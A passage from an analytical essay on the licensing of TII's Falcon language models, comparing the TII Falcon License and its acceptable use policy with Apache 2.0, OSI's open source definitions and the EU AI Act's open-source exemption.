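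Removing the hosting clause left a gap in the policy. A company that distributes the model must pass on the restrictions, but a host that only returns the model's answers arguably doesn't distribute it. The host must also make sure that people using the model on its behalf obey the policy, but paying customers use it on their own behalf. TII might therefore have no contract with a customer who used a hosted Falcon 3 to harass a neighbor. TII could still argue that the host is using the model when it runs it for that customer, and so breaks the policy. A cautious host would copy the four prohibitions into its own terms.

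TII has sometimes been careless about how it attaches its licenses. The license file for Falcon 2 on Hugging Face, *falcon-11B/LICENSE.txt*, contains only a link to a staging site, which is a test copy of a website. The license requires anyone who passes the model on to include a copy of the license, but a developer who simply forwarded the files would have passed on only a link that might stop working.

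The first description file for TII's *Falcon3-7B-Instruct* contained only an "apache-2.0" tag, while the model page's header shows TII's custom license. A user would be unwise to claim Apache rights based on the tag, because the file dates from the first upload and TII may well have added the tag before making the model public.

### Which license covers which model

| Model | Release | License |
|---|---|---|
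| Falcon 2 11B | May 2024 | Falcon 2 11B TII License |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | August 2024 | Falcon Mamba 7B TII License |
| Falcon 3 | December 2024 | TII Falcon License |
| Falcon-H1 | May 2025 | TII Falcon License |
| Falcon H1R 7B | January 2026 | TII Falcon License |
| Falcon-H1-Arabic | January 2026 | Not named in TII's announcement |
| Falcon Perception | Spring 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Falcon-Emirati | October 2026 | Not named in press coverage |

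The general license goes by several names. TII's *Falcon H1 7B Base* page calls it the "Falcon-LLM License", while Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model* calls Falcon-H1's license the TII Falcon License. For Falcon H1R 7B, a reasoning model built on Falcon-H1, TII's *Introducing Falcon H1R 7B* uses "Falcon LLM license" and Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026) uses "Falcon TII License". These names almost certainly refer to the same text, since TII's terms page contains only one general license. But TII titled its May 2023 royalty license the "TII Falcon LLM License", so a lawyer who searches for the name on the model page could find that license instead, whose 10 percent royalty doesn't apply to these models.

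Press summaries can also mislead users. VentureBeat's *TII's Falcon H1R 7B can out-reason models up to 7x its size* gives the older credit sentence and reports that the license terminates automatically if a user breaks the acceptable use policy or starts patent litigation against TII. Under the December 2024 text, breaking the policy does not automatically terminate the license, and a patent suit ends only the user's patent license, as under Apache 2.0.

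The license of the Arabic models is less certain. The first, Falcon Arabic, was not available for download when TII announced it, according to Middle East AI News. TII's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) presents three downloadable successors without naming a license. Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) reports that TII built Falcon-Emirati on Falcon-H1 Arabic and will offer it through its Falcon Chat service, but also names no license. Belonging to the Falcon family doesn't establish which license a model has, so developers would need to check the page they download it from.

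At least one recent Falcon model, *Falcon Perception*, uses plain Apache 2.0. TII's page for the model has the "apache-2.0" tag and mentions no acceptable use policy. The model has 600 million parameters and finds and outlines objects in images from a written description, so it is not a general-purpose language model like Falcon 3. TII (2026) promised in its announcement to release the model as open source, and Apache 2.0 is an open source license.

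### The Falcon app

People who use Falcon through TII's mobile app get far fewer rights than people who download a model. The app's terms, which took effect on November 3, 2025, give TII all rights to the outputs. Users may use the outputs generated for them, but they may not resell or commercially exploit the app, or use it to create, train or improve competing services.

Suppose a translator uses Falcon to draft a brochure for a client. TII claims no rights to the text under its license if the translator runs Falcon 3 on a laptop, but it owns whatever rights exist in the draft if the translator uses the app. It is also unclear whether selling a brochure drafted in the app counts as commercially exploiting the app. A startup may train a rival chatbot on answers from its own copy of Falcon 3, as long as the purpose doesn't conflict with the acceptable use policy, but not on answers from the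 app.

TII can also suspend an app user, with or without notice, if it believes the user has broken the terms. The app's terms specify the law and courts of the United Arab Emirates, whereas the model license specifies neither. The app's terms also incorporate TII's terms for the Falcon models, so app users have to follow both. A person who downloads the weights but never uses the app has not accepted the app's terms.

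### TII's case for the label

TII went back to the term "open source" after calling Falcon-180B "open access". On its website, TII describes Falcon 2 as "Open-Source" and announces a Falcon Foundation to promote the open-sourcing of generative AI. It announced Falcon H1R 7B's license under the heading "Open Source Commitment".

TII does not appear to have published a detailed defense of the label, but its descriptions of the license suggest one. The license is a modified version of Apache 2.0 that lets anyone use, change, sell and host the models for free. The additions are meant to promote responsible use, and Middle East AI News describes the license as one that "encourages responsible and ethical AI development". For a startup choosing a model for a customer service chatbot, the license differs little from Apache 2.0 in practice.

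The European Open Source AI Index, a database that compares how open AI models are, disagrees. Its *Falcon* entry describes the license of Falcon-H1-34B, the largest Falcon-H1 model, as "not an open license". The Index also found no training code and only a small sample of the training data, though it credits TII with publishing the weights and a thorough model page.

The Index's finding on data is less well supported than its finding on the license, which is easy to check because TII publishes the full license text. The Index describes the training data of a 2025 model by quoting an article about RefinedWeb, the web dataset used to train the first Falcon models. The entry dates from September 2025, so it doesn't cover the 2026 releases.

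### The license against the Open Source Definition

The TII Falcon License meets most of the ten criteria. It allows free redistribution and sale without a royalty (criterion 1) and lets users distribute derivative works on the same terms (criterion 3). Its requirement that users mark changed files is compatible with criterion 4, which protects the integrity of the author's source code. Recipients need no further permission from TII (criterion 7), and their rights don't depend on receiving the model as part of a particular product (criterion 8). The license probably also meets criterion 9, which forbids restrictions on other software distributed alongside the licensed work. Criterion 10 requires a license to be neutral between technologies. It was doubtful whether the 180B license met this criterion, because it singled out API access, but the TII Falcon License no longer has that clause.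 None of the ten criteria rules out a credit sentence.

The license clearly fails criterion 6, which bars discrimination against fields of endeavor, because the policy forbids whole kinds of use, probably including weapons development. The problem is worse because TII can add prohibitions after a company has built its product.

The license may also fail criterion 5, which bars discrimination against persons or groups. The policy makes obeying every applicable law a condition of use, and OSI objects to licenses that turn export law into a license term. This failure is less certain than the one under criterion 6 because TII doesn't exclude any group by name.

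Criterion 2 requires source code. The license defines "Source" as the preferred form for making modifications, including training datasets, and "Object" as the result of processing Source, including a trained model. It states that TII initially releases each model in Object form only. By its own definitions, TII therefore calls the equivalent of a compiled program open source. TII could fairly reply that, in practice, developers modify language models by fine-tuning the weights, which they have.

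### The release against the Open Source AI Definition

Falcon-H1 does not meet the Open Source AI Definition, regardless of its data. Its acceptable use policy conflicts with the freedom to use a system for any purpose, and the definition requires OSI-approved terms for the weights. If the Index is right that TII has not published the training code, Falcon-H1 also fails the definition's code requirement.

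The data information is harder to judge. TII describes how it trains its models, sometimes in detail. VentureBeat, citing TII's technical report, says that mathematics made up 56.8 percent of the tokens in the first stage of training for Falcon H1R 7B, and code 29.8 percent. But these figures cover the further training that turned a Falcon-H1 model into a reasoning model. To build an equivalent system, a skilled person would also need to know what data went into Falcon-H1 and where to get it.

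OSI's volunteers had expected Falcon to pass if TII changed the legal terms. The Index's findings suggest that new terms would not be enough for Falcon-H1, though the volunteers may have looked at an earlier model whose data TII had partly released. An Apache 2.0 license isn't enough for Falcon Perception either. TII links to code for running the model, but the definition also requires the code for training it and processing its data.

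Another Abu Dhabi institute, IFM, has shown that a fuller release is possible. Its six K2 Horizon models, released in September 2026, range from one for smartwatches to one with 375 billion parameters. The Express Tribune reports that IFM published the weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) so that researchers can retrace how the models developed. IFM's founder, Eric Xing, called the release a reference point for a "truly open" model. The article doesn't name the license, so it doesn't show whether K2 Horizon meets OSI's definition, but IFM has published the parts that the Index could not find for Falcon-H1.

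### Whether use restrictions are worth having

The best argument for TII's policy is that once people have downloaded a model, the license is the only control TII has left. If a fraud ring builds a product on Falcon 3, TII at least has grounds to sue. The policy also helps people who want to behave well. An engineer whose manager asks for a tool to harass critics can point out that the company would be breaking its license. And if the realistic alternative were no release at all, nearly everyone would be better off with a lightly restricted model.

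Critics can reply that such terms mostly burden careful companies, whose lawyers may advise against Falcon because they can't tell what "disparage" covers or what TII will add later. A fraud ring will ignore the policy, and TII is unlikely to find out which model it used. The policy also overlaps heavily with the law. Fraud is already illegal, so the first prohibition mainly gives TII its own legal claim, in addition to those that prosecutors and victims have.

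TII's own releases further weaken its case. Anyone who dislikes the policy can use Falcon-40B, an older, less capable model without one. Falcon Perception, a new model that picks out people and objects in crowded images, has obvious uses in surveillance, but TII released it under Apache 2.0. TII may have judged the risk to be low, but it hasn't explained why a text model needs restrictions that an image model doesn't.

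The policy probably does a little good and a little harm. A short list of serious, clearly defined harms, which TII could not extend for existing users, would keep most of the benefit with much less uncertainty. It would still conflict with criterion 6. People can reasonably want use restrictions on a model, but that is an argument for a different kind of license, such as those already called OpenRAIL.

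### What the label changes in the European Union

In the European Union, the label can affect a developer's legal duties. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to inform companies that build on their models. Developers outside the EU, such as TII, must also appoint a representative there. The Act waives these duties for models under a free and open source license that allows access, use, modification and distribution, if the developer also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

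This exemption is easier to meet than OSI's AI definition because it doesn't require publishing training code. It doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has such risk. Falcon-180B's training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, which is below that threshold.

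In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which license terms rule out the exemption. These include restrictions to research or non-commercial use, bans on redistribution, restrictions triggered by the number of users, and requirements to get a separate commercial license for particular uses. The last of these would disqualify the royalty license, and probably the 180B license too because of its hosting clause. The TII Falcon License contains none of these terms. The Act also allows licenses to require credit, so the credit sentence should not disqualify it.

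The acceptable use policy is harder to assess. The guidelines seem to allow proportionate safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. TII could defend the ban on exploiting minors as such a term, and perhaps the ban on harmful false information, but it would struggle to defend the ban on disparaging others that way. TII can also change the policy, so a license that qualifies for the exemption today might not qualify after the next update.

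TII therefore has a plausible but uncertain claim to the exemption for Falcon H1R 7B. If TII relied on the exemption and the Commission disagreed, TII would have to give regulators the documentation and appoint a representative in the EU. Using Apache 2.0, as TII did for Falcon Perception, would remove the doubt about the license.
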